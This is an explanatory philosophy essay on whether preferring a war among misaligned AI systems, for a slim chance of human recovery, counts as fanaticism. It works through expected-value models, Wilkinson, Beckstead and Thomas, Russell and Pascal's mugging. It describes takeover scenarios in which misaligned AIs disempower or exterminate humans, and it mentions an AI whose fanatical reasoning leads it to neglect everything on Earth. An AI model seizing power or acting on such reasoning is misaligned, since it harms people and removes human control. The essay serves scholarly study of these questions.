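# Fanaticism and the choice to accept higher extinction risk for a slim chance of human recovery

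## The choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order

In ethics and decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however small, is better than a certain good, however large. Philosophers mostly argue about it in connection with charity and global catastrophes, where they ask how much good people should give up today to make a vast, flourishing future very slightly more probable. The same question arises if humans are going to lose control of the world to misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what humans want. Suppose people can still influence whether those systems settle into one stable order or fight each other. A stable order might well keep humans alive, though without any say in their future. A war would be more likely to kill everyone, but it might leave a slim chance that survivors take the world back and build something enormously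 valuable. Anyone who prefers war for the sake of that chance is open to the charge of fanaticism.

People who work on AI safety already have reason to ask which of two bad worlds they would rather push towards. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, ask whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or several will shape the future. They look for interventions that make the second outcome more likely, and they tell readers who think a single superintelligence would be safer to reverse every recommendation.

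### Two worlds and three outcomes

In a unified AI order, a single misaligned AI system or a lasting coalition of them holds stable power. In AI conflict, several misaligned systems fight or race destructively for control. Humans have lost power either way, so *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts both as routes to the same catastrophe, the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many".

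AI systems that start as rivals don't have to end up in conflict. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which three AI systems come close to a world war and then strike a bargain. One takes half of outer space, the other two take a quarter each, and together they build a fourth system to enforce the deal. One of the three is aligned and negotiates on behalf of the United States and its allies, so the scenario falls outside the supposition made here. If all three had been misaligned, the same bargain would have produced a unified AI order.

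Each world can end in one of three ways for humans:

- Extinction: no humans remain.
- Disempowered survival: humans live on but permanently lack control of their future.
- Recovery: humans regain control and go on to build a very valuable long-term future.

Disempowered survival is a serious possibility. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not cause extinction, a judgement it describes as very speculative. A unified AI order is not safe either. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems win a war with the help of their human supporters and then rule jointly, giving the surviving humans pleasant, entertaining lives. Once the economy no longer needs people, the two systems, still at peace with each other, harvest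 the whole biosphere, including humans, for building materials and fuel.

Conflict between AIs could raise both the risk of human extinction and the chance of recovery. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that in a long war, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of fighting that has nothing to do with it. But Wu (2022) suggests in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that an AI with powerful rivals may deal with them before it turns to humans, who could use the time to rebuild their strength in secret.

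Neither work describes exactly this scenario. Wu thinks extermination is far less likely with many AI systems than with one, but the essay describes a stalemate in which no system can destroy another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards several superintelligences partly because some might be aligned, but the assumption here is that none are. They also make an exception for persistent conflict, which is the case considered here. Humans may also have little to bargain with. In the bargaining model in Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, people whom an AI neither needs nor has reason to fear stay as well off as before only if the AI is aligned with them. And Wu suggests only that humans could regain "some of their power", which is much less than recovery. If both effects are nonetheless real, they still have to be weighed against each other.

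### Prospects and expected value

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The most common way to compare prospects is by expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes the calculation as identifying the possible outcomes, multiplying the value of each by its probability, and adding up the results. A 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives, so by this standard it is better than saving four for certain, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

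Now give extinction the value 0, disempowered survival the value d, and recovery the value V. Assume that d is above zero, so that living under AI rule is better than nobody living at all, and that V is greater than d. In either world, let e be the probability of extinction and r the probability of recovery. Disempowered survival takes up the remaining probability, 1 − e − r. The expected value of that world is therefore

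e·0 + (1 − e − r)·d + r·V = d − e·d + r(V − d).

The right-hand side starts with d, the value if survival under AI rule were certain. It then subtracts the expected loss from extinction and adds the expected gain from recovery over mere survival.

Write Δe for the added extinction risk, which is the probability of extinction under AI conflict minus its probability under a unified AI order. Write Δr for the added recovery chance, calculated in the same way. Subtracting the expected value of the unified order from that of conflict cancels the leading d and leaves

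Δr(V − d) − Δe·d.

So conflict has the higher expected value exactly when

**Δr(V − d) > Δe·d.**

The left side is the extra chance of recovery multiplied by how much better recovery is than survival under AI rule. The right side is the extra risk of extinction multiplied by the value extinction would destroy. If Δr is positive, dividing through shows that V/d must exceed the break-even point of 1 + Δe/Δr.

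Setting the value of extinction at 0 is only a choice of scale. If extinction had some other value x, the condition would be Δr(V − d) > Δe(d − x), and the ratio V/d would become (V − x)/(d − x). Calling recovery a thousand times as valuable as disempowered survival therefore means that the gap in value between recovery and extinction is a thousand times the gap between disempowered survival and extinction.

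Some stipulated numbers show how the inequality behaves.

| Outcome | Value | Unified AI order | AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Disempowered survival | d | 75% | 24.9999% |
| Recovery | V | 0% | 0.0001% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The unified order has an expected value of 0.75d, and conflict has an expected value of 0.249999d + 0.000001V. Here Δe is one half and Δr is one in a million, so conflict has the higher expected value only if V is more than 500,001 times d. If V is 100,000 times d, conflict is worth about 0.35d, which is less than the unified order. If V is a million times d, conflict is worth about 1.25d, which is well above the unified order. In both cases, conflict carries a three in four chance that everyone dies and a one in a million chance that humans regain control.

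The break-even point is much more sensitive to Δr than to Δe. With Δe at one half, if conflict adds a 10% chance of recovery, V need only be more than six times d. At 1% the figure is 51, at one in a thousand it is 501, and at one in a billion it is 500,000,001. Changes in Δe have a smaller effect because it can never exceed one. A Redwood Research author suggests that a reader's actions shouldn't change much if extinction after a takeover turns out to be 90% likely rather than 10% likely. Something similar holds here. If a unified order already carried a 90% risk of extinction, conflict could add at most ten percentage points, and with Δr at one in a million the break-even ratio would be at most about 100,000. If the unified order carried a 10% risk, the ratio could reach about 900,000. That ninefold difference is smaller than the effect of a tenfold error in Δr.

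### What fanaticism is

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a definition that others have largely followed. Fanaticism is the view that for any probability ε greater than zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, however large, there is some finite value W such that getting W with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

To apply fanaticism, one first fixes the probability and the sure good, then looks for a payoff large enough to outweigh them. Fanaticism therefore implies that some prize would be big enough to justify a long shot, not that every long shot with a big prize is worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same condition recklessness, because other writers have used "fanaticism" for several related ideas.

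Wilkinson's own example concerns a donor with $2,000. One charity is certain to prevent a death from malaria with the money. Another does speculative research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed as a medium for computation in the far future. If the research succeeds and the universe has the right structure, infinitely many blissful lives will follow. The donation might have a one in 10^100 chance of making the difference. The research still has the higher expected value, though Wilkinson admits to finding that verdict counterintuitive. A large enough finite number of lives would raise the same puzzle, and the definition of fanaticism needs only finite values.

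Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value and thinks there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be is committed to fanaticism. A one-in-a-million chance of a payoff worth more than a million times v has a higher expected value than a sure good worth v. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero, as long as the payoff is large enough.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) defines fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires. It defines anti-fanaticism as the contrary claim that, for some sure good and some probability, people are rationally required to prefer the sure good to any payoff, however large, at that probability or less. Both claims could be false, since rationality might require neither preference. An argument that defeats fanaticism may leave this possibility open, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone who prefers AI conflict is irrational.

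This technical sense has little to do with the everyday one, in which a fanatic is a zealot. A mild person who ranks charities by expected value may be a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense, while a zealot who gives no weight to very small probabilities is not.

This choice also differs from Pascal's wager, because recovery as defined here is a finite good. Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God involves an infinite reward, and an infinite V would satisfy the break-even inequality for any positive Δr, whether one in a million or one in a googol. With a finite V, the size of the probability matters, so there is a break-even figure to calculate. Beckstead and Thomas use the label "infinity obsession" for theories on which any chance of an infinite payoff is better than every guaranteed finite one. They argue that reckless theories are also infinity obsessed, but the two conditions are distinct.

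A closer relative is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into the academic literature in 2009, in which someone persuades a victim to accept a certain loss by promising a vast payoff that almost certainly won't come. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, uses two examples to separate mugging from fanaticism. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for the same pocket change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value, but would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits everything people know about weather, whereas the spell would overturn their whole picture of the world.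 The shifty man can also always promise to save more people if a quadrillion isn't enough.

Recovery after AI conflict is more like the snow example. Nobody is promising a payoff that they can inflate at will, and human survivors could outlast machines that have wrecked each other without breaking any law of nature. This somewhat weakens the comparison with a mugging, but it doesn't show that the gamble is a good one, since a long shot can involve nothing outlandish and still not be worth the risk.

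### When the charge applies

Preferring AI conflict looks fanatical only when three conditions hold: people give up something good and likely, the payoff is very unlikely, and only the size of the payoff makes the gamble look worthwhile. The stipulated example meets all three. The unified order gives humans a 75% chance of surviving, conflict cuts that to about 25%, and only an enormous payoff V could make up for the loss.

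Change the numbers and the charge can fall away:

- If life under AI rule were so miserable that d was below zero, extinction would be preferable to it, and conflict could have the higher expected value with no chance of recovery at all. That would be a bleak judgement about d, with nothing Pascalian in it.
- If conflict added a 10% chance of recovery, accepting it for a V ten times d would be a bold bet of a familiar kind, like a dangerous operation that might restore a patient's health.
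- If Δe were also one in a million, V would need to be only a little more than twice d. A minute Δr is no sign of fanaticism when the added risk is just as minute.

The disproportion between Δe and Δr therefore triggers the charge of fanaticism. But a person's answer to this one gamble doesn't settle whether they are a fanatic, because fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero. Someone might accept one chance in a million but refuse one in a trillion regardless of the prize. A fanatic could also prefer the unified order because they think V is only a thousand times d.

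The example also differs from Wilkinson's definition in that the unified order offers a 75% chance of survival, not a certainty, and its chance of recovery is zero only by stipulation. If recovery instead had a 10% chance under the unified order and a 10.0001% chance under conflict, no outcome would be wildly improbable, but choosing conflict would raise the chance of recovery by only 0.0001 percentage points.

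Tarsney illustrates the general point with two choices. The first is between a sure gain of 1 and a probability 2ε of gaining 1/ε, for a tiny ε. The gamble has an expected value of 2, which is 1 more than the sure gain. In the second, the prize of 1/ε already has a probability of nearly one half, and a person can either add 1 to every outcome or raise the probability of the prize by 2ε. Raising the probability is again better by exactly 1 in expected value. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds expected value fanatical in the first choice will also find it fanatical in the second, and adds that real decisions, such as voting or trying to prevent extinction, are nearly always like the second. The difference between the two choices doesn't affect the break-even inequality, which depends on the probability of recovery only through Δr. But it can reverse the verdict of theories that ignore small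 probabilities or limit how much value can count.

Wilkinson, Beckstead and Thomas, and Tarsney write about charities, lifespans and the prevention of catastrophe. None of them discusses war among AI systems. Applying their arguments to AI conflict is a further step, and the three-outcome model is part of it.

Philosophers disagree about fanaticism because every alternative also has unattractive implications. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of prospects must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A timid theory lets a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweigh any increase in its size, which is hardly more attractive than recklessness. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad option, and on that view the gamble is right if V is large enough. Critics answer that such results refute fanaticism, and that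 trading probable survival for a one-in-a-million chance of recovery is a Pascalian mistake. Many economists put an upper limit on utility, the measure of how much an outcome counts in a decision, which limits how much even the best recovery can add. Some philosophers, including Nick Smith and Bradley Monton, would let people disregard probabilities below some threshold, so whether they would reject the gamble depends largely on whether one in a million falls below it. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) defends the view that a range of attitudes to extreme risks is rationally permissible, and that only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are not.

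Whichever of these is right, choosing between the two worlds requires some estimate of Δr and of how far V exceeds d. If a war among AI systems would not raise the chance of recovery, the unified order is better on all of them.

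## Defences of fanaticism and the case for taking the gamble

Until recently, the few philosophers who accepted fanatical gambles mostly did so because expected value theory required it. This is a weak defence, since many people see such gambles as a reason to reject the theory. Wilkinson therefore argues for fanaticism from weaker premises, and Beckstead and Thomas, who don't endorse it, work out what one must accept to avoid it. If the arguments succeed, someone could prefer AI conflict for a one-in-a-million chance of recovery without making any mistake about risk, provided recovery is valuable enough.

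### Dyson's Wager

Dyson's Wager is Wilkinson's name for the choice between preventing one death from malaria and funding research on positronium computers. Expected value theory favours the research, and would do so even if $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria. Denying that value is the sum of the happiness in all lives does little to avoid such wagers. Averageism, pure egalitarianism and views that give priority to the worst off also allow outcomes of unlimited value, so they produce similar wagers.

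Wilkinson defines fanaticism by comparing a sure good, v, with a tiny chance of a much larger good, V, and 0 otherwise. He assumes that value has no natural zero, so the three numbers can stand for any three outcomes whose values differ by the right amounts, even if all three contain billions of happy people. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with a sure Utopia and a tiny chance of a Mega Utopia. However good Utopia is, a fanatic prefers the tiny chance if Mega Utopia is sufficiently better. A fanatic therefore can't dismiss AI conflict just because life under AI rule might be very pleasant.

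To apply the definition, let extinction be 0, disempowered survival v and recovery V. The application also needs a principle that few decision theorists dispute, Stochastic Dominance. Suppose that for every level of value, one prospect is at least as likely as another to reach it. Then the first is at least as good, and if it is strictly more likely to reach some level, it is better. In the earlier example, AI conflict had a one-in-a-million chance of recovery and a 75% risk of extinction, while the unified AI order had no chance of recovery and a 25% risk of extinction. The argument then runs:

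1. By fanaticism, for some V, a one-in-a-million chance of recovery with extinction otherwise is better than certain disempowered survival.
2. By Stochastic Dominance, AI conflict is better than that gamble, because about a quarter of the time humans survive under AI rule instead of dying out.
3. By Stochastic Dominance again, certain disempowered survival is better than the unified AI order, which might end in extinction.
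4. So, for that V, AI conflict is better than the unified AI order.

Fanaticism alone doesn't settle the matter if the unified order also has some chance of recovery. A defender can then add a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call eventwise dominance. On this principle, one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good supposing that some proposition is true, and better supposing that it is false. If we set aside the cases in which humans would recover either way, the remaining choice is like the original one.

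Most people find the conclusion absurd. Wilkinson gives that reaction little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites evidence that jurors are as ready to convict on a fingerprint match with a one in 100 chance of being false as on one with a one in a million chance, and that many people consider an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason to distrust snap judgements about long odds. It is a weaker reason to dismiss resistance to AI conflict, because the conflict in the example triples the risk of extinction, and people can object to that without understanding tiny probabilities.

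Wilkinson also answers Bradley Monton, who argues that maximising expected value works only over a long run of choices, and that people live only once. Wilkinson replies that what matters in ethics is how the whole world goes, and that so many agents affect it that long shots will eventually succeed. This reply fits charity better than AI conflict. Humanity could probably make this bet only once, since a loss would usually leave nobody to try again, so the long run would have to include other civilisations making similar choices. Wilkinson thinks it plausible that the world contains infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a large assumption on which to base a war.

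### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and the trades continue, each multiplying the payoff by ten and cutting its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

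The same chain can start from a unified AI order so secure that humanity is certain to survive, though disempowered. The first trade offers a 99.9% chance of something ten times as valuable, perhaps a world where humans govern their own small territory, and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Later trades offer fuller recoveries, and then recovered civilisations that spread further and last longer.

| Trades | Value if the gamble succeeds | Probability of success |
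|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | 100% |
| 1 | 10d | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100d | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 × d | 37% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 × d | about one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 × d | less than one in 10^21 |

In every row below the first, failure means extinction. If each row is better than the one above it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last row is better than the first, which means that a near-hopeless chance of a vast recovered civilisation is better than humanity's certain survival under AI rule.

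The first few trades may look less attractive here than in the deathbed case, where the person was about to die anyway, because a 0.1% risk of extinction is serious. But the paradox doesn't depend on these numbers. A defender can cut the probability by a billionth each time and increase the payoff by as much as anyone wants, and the chain of trades will still end at a tiny probability.

Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story. A theory is timid if, however strictly one defines "slight", there is some payoff for which no increase in size makes up for a slight cut in probability. If a theory isn't timid, then on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in any payoff makes up for a slight cut in its probability. Starting from any sure payoff, one can then repeatedly cut the probability slightly and raise the payoff enough to make each new prospect better than the last. A finite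 number of these cuts brings the probability from one down to any positive number, however small. If betterness is transitive, the final long shot is better than the sure payoff, and a theory that ranks them this way is reckless. So every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive.

Even if the cuts keep getting smaller, the probability won't stay above a floor such as one half, because once it is close enough, one slight cut takes it to the floor and another takes it below.

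Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside. It helps little in the deathbed case, since someone who finds each trade attractive still makes all 50,000 of them. It would help more in the decision about AI conflict, where a person faces a single comparison. They could accept that each row in the table is better than the one above it and still deny that the last is better than the first. But "better than" would then no longer put the options in order, and few people would accept that to avoid one conclusion.

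That leaves timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas have a good argument for making the trades. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A first change makes it save 10,000 lives when it works, except that 1% of those times it partly fails and saves 999. This is surely better, because a rescue that works will almost certainly save ten times as many lives, and at worst it saves one fewer. A second change raises the number to 100,000 lives, or 998 in the bad case. After 1,000 changes, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and it saves nobody in the bad case. The probability of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%, and no single step lost more than one life. A timid theory must reject some step in a sequence like this.

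Wilkinson calls the premise behind such chains Minimal Tradeoffs: there is some fixed fraction by which one can always cut the probability of a payoff and compensate with a larger payoff. He admits that some readers will find it easier to reject this premise than to accept fanaticism, and that rejecting it causes no obvious problem beyond being counterintuitive. In his other arguments, he looks for a further problem with rejecting it.

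### Changing the scale

Under Wilkinson's next premise, Scale Independence, a prospect that is at least as good as another remains so if we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. Value has no natural unit, so outcomes worth 1 and 2 on one scale are worth 1,000 and 2,000 on another.

Suppose fanaticism is false, and that a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, however good the recovery, is never better than certain disempowered survival, which has value d. The same long shot could compare with a smaller sure good in two ways.

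- It might be better than some smaller good, such as the certain survival of one village under AI rule. Multiply the values on both sides until the village is worth as much as d. The recovery is now just a larger recovery, and no recovery at those odds is better than d. The ranking has changed although all the proportions are the same, so Scale Independence fails.
- It might not be better than any sure good at all, not even one extra pleasant minute for one person before humanity dies out. Now raise the probability from one in a million to certainty in tiny steps. Somewhere there must be two neighbouring probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, where no payoff at the lower one is better than any payoff at the higher one. A galaxy of flourishing people at the lower probability would be no better than that extra minute at the higher.

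Bounded utility violates Scale Independence, while theories that ignore small probabilities have the abrupt jump. Wilkinson finds both more absurd than fanaticism.

The jump is very hard to defend, but the failure of Scale Independence seems more tolerable. Wilkinson argues that diminishing returns make sense for dollars or apples but not for value itself, since an extra unit of value is by definition worth one unit. A critic can accept this and still think the stakes affect which risks are acceptable. Someone willing to bet a village's survival at certain odds might refuse to bet the whole species' survival at the same odds, without thinking that each person counts for less when there are more people.

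### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Population ethicists have a standard objection to averageism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people who reject fanaticism have the same problem.

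Beckstead and Thomas's version uses a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives here under the first option | N | 0 | 0 |
| Lives here under the second option | 0 | n | 0 |
| Total under the first option | N + n | 0 | 0 |
| Total under the second option | n | n | 0 |

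If we consider only what happens here, the first option is obviously better because it offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But counting lives elsewhere too, the choice is between N + n lives with probability p and n lives with the very slightly higher probability p + q. In some such case, a timid theory implies that the first option is not better. Under a timid theory, the choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order could therefore depend on how people in another galaxy fare.

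Wilkinson's version works even if distant events are uncorrelated with local ones. It starts with Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better. This principle prevents what actually happened in ancient Egypt from deciding whether AI conflict is better than a unified order, but uncertainty about what happened there can still affect the comparison.

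Let B be the unknown total value of what happened there, unrelated to anything people do now, and pick any target u for the value of the whole world. Adding a sure good v to B makes the difference only if B falls short of u by v or less. Adding a gamble with probability ε of an enormous V makes the difference if B falls short at all and the gamble pays off. So, if V is large enough, the gamble is at least as likely to reach the target whenever

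P(u − v ≤ B < u) ≤ ε · P(B < u).

The left side of the inequality is the probability that B lands in a narrow strip just below the target. If B is spread out enough, the strip contains so little probability that the inequality holds for every target. The gamble plus B then stochastically dominates the sure good plus B. A Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak and very heavy tails, is wide enough if its scale is at least v/ε. For a one-in-a-million chance of recovery against certain disempowered survival, a scale of a million times d is enough.

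So people who reject the gamble when they leave Egypt out of the calculation must accept it if they are uncertain enough about Egypt. Wilkinson concedes that historians may know too much about Egypt for anyone to be that uncertain. But less is known about the rest of the universe, and Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to require people to accept many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better.

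The final argument uses the Indus Valley Civilisation, a Bronze Age society about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism but accepts Stochastic Dominance and Background Independence. While they are uncertain enough about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, they must consider the gamble better, and so favour AI conflict. Once they learn what happened there, the background becomes a fixed value, and they must go back to thinking that the gamble is no better, whatever they learned. Since they already know this, it seems irrational not to change their minds now.

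### Russell's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that both arguments from remote events rest on general principles that lead to contradictions. The distant-galaxy argument relies on Separability, the principle that one prospect is better than another exactly when it remains better after adding the same background prospect to both. Russell adapts an earlier proof to show that Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance.

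A coin is flipped until it lands heads, and lottery W creates 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of flips. A bonus coin is then flipped once, which affects lotteries X and Y but not W.

| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2^n | 1 | 2·2^n − 1 | 2·2^n | 2·2^n |
| Tails | 2^n | 2·2^n − 1 | 1 | 2·2^n | 2·2^n |

X has a one in two chance of creating one life, a one in four chance of three, a one in eight chance of seven, and so on. W has the same chances of creating two, four and eight. By Stochastic Dominance, W is better than both X and Y. If Separability holds, one W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land.

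The Indus Valley argument is no stronger. Its main principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection, is that if A wouldn't be better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A isn't better than B now. But a fanatic can construct a lottery that is better than every one of its possible prizes, because its ever larger prizes more than make up for their shrinking probabilities. If two such lotteries are run independently and the second has slightly larger prizes, then the second is better by Stochastic Dominance. Yet whichever prize the second yields, that prize is no better than the first lottery, so Negative Reflection implies that the second lottery isn't better. The two principles together therefore imply that fanaticism is false, although both are premises in an argument for it.

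Russell also points out that the same two principles rule out incomparable outcomes, meaning pairs where neither outcome is better and the two aren't equally good. Anyone who considers safety under AI rule and human self-government incomparable therefore couldn't use the Indus Valley argument, even if it had no other faults.

Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Weaker versions of the principles are consistent, and some of them still support fanaticism. One is Separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes, when combined with Stochastic Dominance and the assumption that a large enough gain in one place can always make up for a loss in another. But it is hard to see why distant events should be irrelevant only when they have finitely many possible outcomes.

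Russell also weakens Negative Reflection to a version of the Sure Thing Principle that covers only questions with finitely many answers. Combined with Background Independence and some further assumptions, this principle implies that either fanaticism or negative fanaticism is true. Negative fanaticism is the view that any sure loss is better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently terrible one. A supporter of AI conflict needs a stronger result, because negative fanaticism could count against war among AI systems if it carried even a tiny chance of something far worse than extinction.

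### What survives

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes that Separability is false in general, and defends it only for background events that are independent of the prospects being compared. This restricted principle doesn't apply to Russell's lotteries, which all depend on the same coins, but it does apply to events in ancient Egypt, and combined with Stochastic Dominance it still implies fanaticism. Wilkinson also gives a reason to accept the restricted principle without the general one. Whatever people discover about Egypt, they face the same two options with the same fixed amount of value added to each, which is in effect the same comparison. If one option would be better after every possible discovery, it should be better now.

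This repair is consistent as far as Wilkinson can tell, but it proves much more than fanaticism. The same reasoning implies that whenever two prospects differ in expected value, the one with the higher expected value is better. If that is right, the break-even inequality is the correct test, and in the example AI conflict is better whenever V exceeds 500,001 times d. But the same test would also apply at ordinary odds. If a unified order guaranteed survival and conflict offered a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a recovery worth 2.01 times d, conflict would be better. Many people would refuse to risk humanity on a coin toss for that gain, whatever they think about tiny probabilities. Anyone who thinks this refusal is even permissible has to reject one of Wilkinson's premises.

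Another way to avoid both of Russell's contradictions is to restrict the original principles to prospects with finite expected values. The principles would then be consistent, because expected value theory satisfies them all. They would still support fanaticism because, as Wilkinson notes, a Laplace distribution has a finite expected value and can play the role of B. But the restriction is hard to justify. If what happened in Egypt is irrelevant because nobody can change it now, it should stay irrelevant even if Queen Nefertiti once played a lottery with an infinite expected value. Wilkinson uses this example against the restriction to finitely many outcomes, and it applies equally here.

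*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a way to compare lotteries of this kind. Ordinary expected value theory treats W and a 50% chance of W as equally good, since both have infinite expected value. The paper instead uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. W then has an expected value of log₂(ω), where ω is infinite, and a 50% chance of W has half that. This approach requires giving up the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. It weakens one common reason for insisting on bounded utility, but it doesn't help defend Separability, because Russell's proof applies however one ranks the lotteries.

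Russell's objections therefore seriously weaken the arguments from remote events, which no longer look like proofs that rejecting fanaticism is irrational. The repaired versions depend on premises that a cautious person can reasonably doubt. Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism also leads to fanaticism only in a weak form, and only with more contentious premises. Beckstead and Thomas's three-way choice, which the devil's trades illustrate, uses neither Separability nor Negative Reflection, so Russell's objections don't affect it. It remains the strongest reason to take the gamble seriously, though it doesn't show that recklessness is the right choice of the three.

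### Fanaticism through moral uncertainty

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a route to reckless preferences for people who think fanaticism is probably false. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is correct. Each candidate ranks prospects by expected utility, using its own utility function, and so do the person's own preferences. Suppose also that if every candidate ranks A at least as high as B, and at least one ranks it higher, they prefer A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates' functions, with a positive weight on each:

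u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ.

If even one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless theory, however small, makes their preferences reckless. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the same conclusion in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*.

Someone who gives only a small weight to a theory with no limit on the value of recovery is still reckless, but needs a much better recovery to justify the gamble. Suppose they put 1% of the weight on that theory and 99% on one that never counts recovery as more than twice as good as disempowered survival. If the two theories agree about the value of disempowered survival, the break-even ratio in the example rises from 500,001 to about 50 million.

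Beckstead and Thomas think this result might be a reason to reject expected utility as a way of handling moral uncertainty. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Their objection has some merit, because under expected utility, whether to risk human extinction can depend on a theory we are almost sure is false. That looks like another case of fanaticism, so the method is an odd way to defend fanaticism to someone who doubts it.

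### From some payoff to human recovery

Even if fanaticism is true and some finite payoff would justify the gamble, human recovery may be worth less than that payoff, possibly far less. In the devil's trades, reaching odds of one in a million takes 13,809 cuts of 0.1%, and the size of the recovery needed to justify the final gamble depends on how much extra value a person requires for each cut.

| Extra value required for each 0.1% cut | Recovery needed at one in a million |
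|---|---|
| Just over 0.1% | Just over a million times d |
| 0.5% | About 10^30 times d |
| 1% | About 5 × 10^59 times d |
| Twice as much | About 10^4,157 times d |
| Ten times as much | 10^13,809 times d |

Only the first row matches expected value theory. The tenfold increases that make the devil's offers tempting lead to a payoff that no human civilisation could plausibly provide. Russell quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, could hold 10^23 biological humans, about 10^13 times the present population. If the value of recovery grew in proportion to population, a recovery of that size would satisfy someone who required 0.2% more value for each cut, but not someone who required 0.25%. These two people could accept every premise of the argument for recklessness and still disagree about AI conflict.

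The arguments for fanaticism also concern only which prospect is better, not what anyone may do to bring it about. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think people should often choose the best prospect, but they don't claim people always should. The cases they have in mind involve no rights violations or objectionable unfairness, which rules out a war that would probably kill billions of people who never agreed to the bet.

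## The case that taking the gamble is a Pascalian mistake

Critics of fanaticism describe cases in which a fanatic would do something that seems absurd. They also argue that fanaticism conflicts with principles about risk that are at least as plausible as the ones Wilkinson uses to defend it. They were not writing about war among AI systems, but both objections bear on whether anyone should prefer such a war for a one-in-a-million chance of human recovery.

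### Pascal's mugging

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless paid five dollars. The carets stand for the arrows in Donald Knuth's notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again.

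Yudkowsky argued that such a threat may not lose credibility as fast as it gains victims. In one common formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit of length halves the probability. Adding an arrow to the number of victims makes the description only slightly longer, so it divides the probability by a modest factor while multiplying the number of victims by more than anyone could write down. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible is long. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives practically 3^^^^3.

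Yudkowsky worried mainly about an AI that reasons this way, since it might neglect everything on Earth because of such threats. He would not pay the stranger himself, but admitted he could not satisfactorily explain why.

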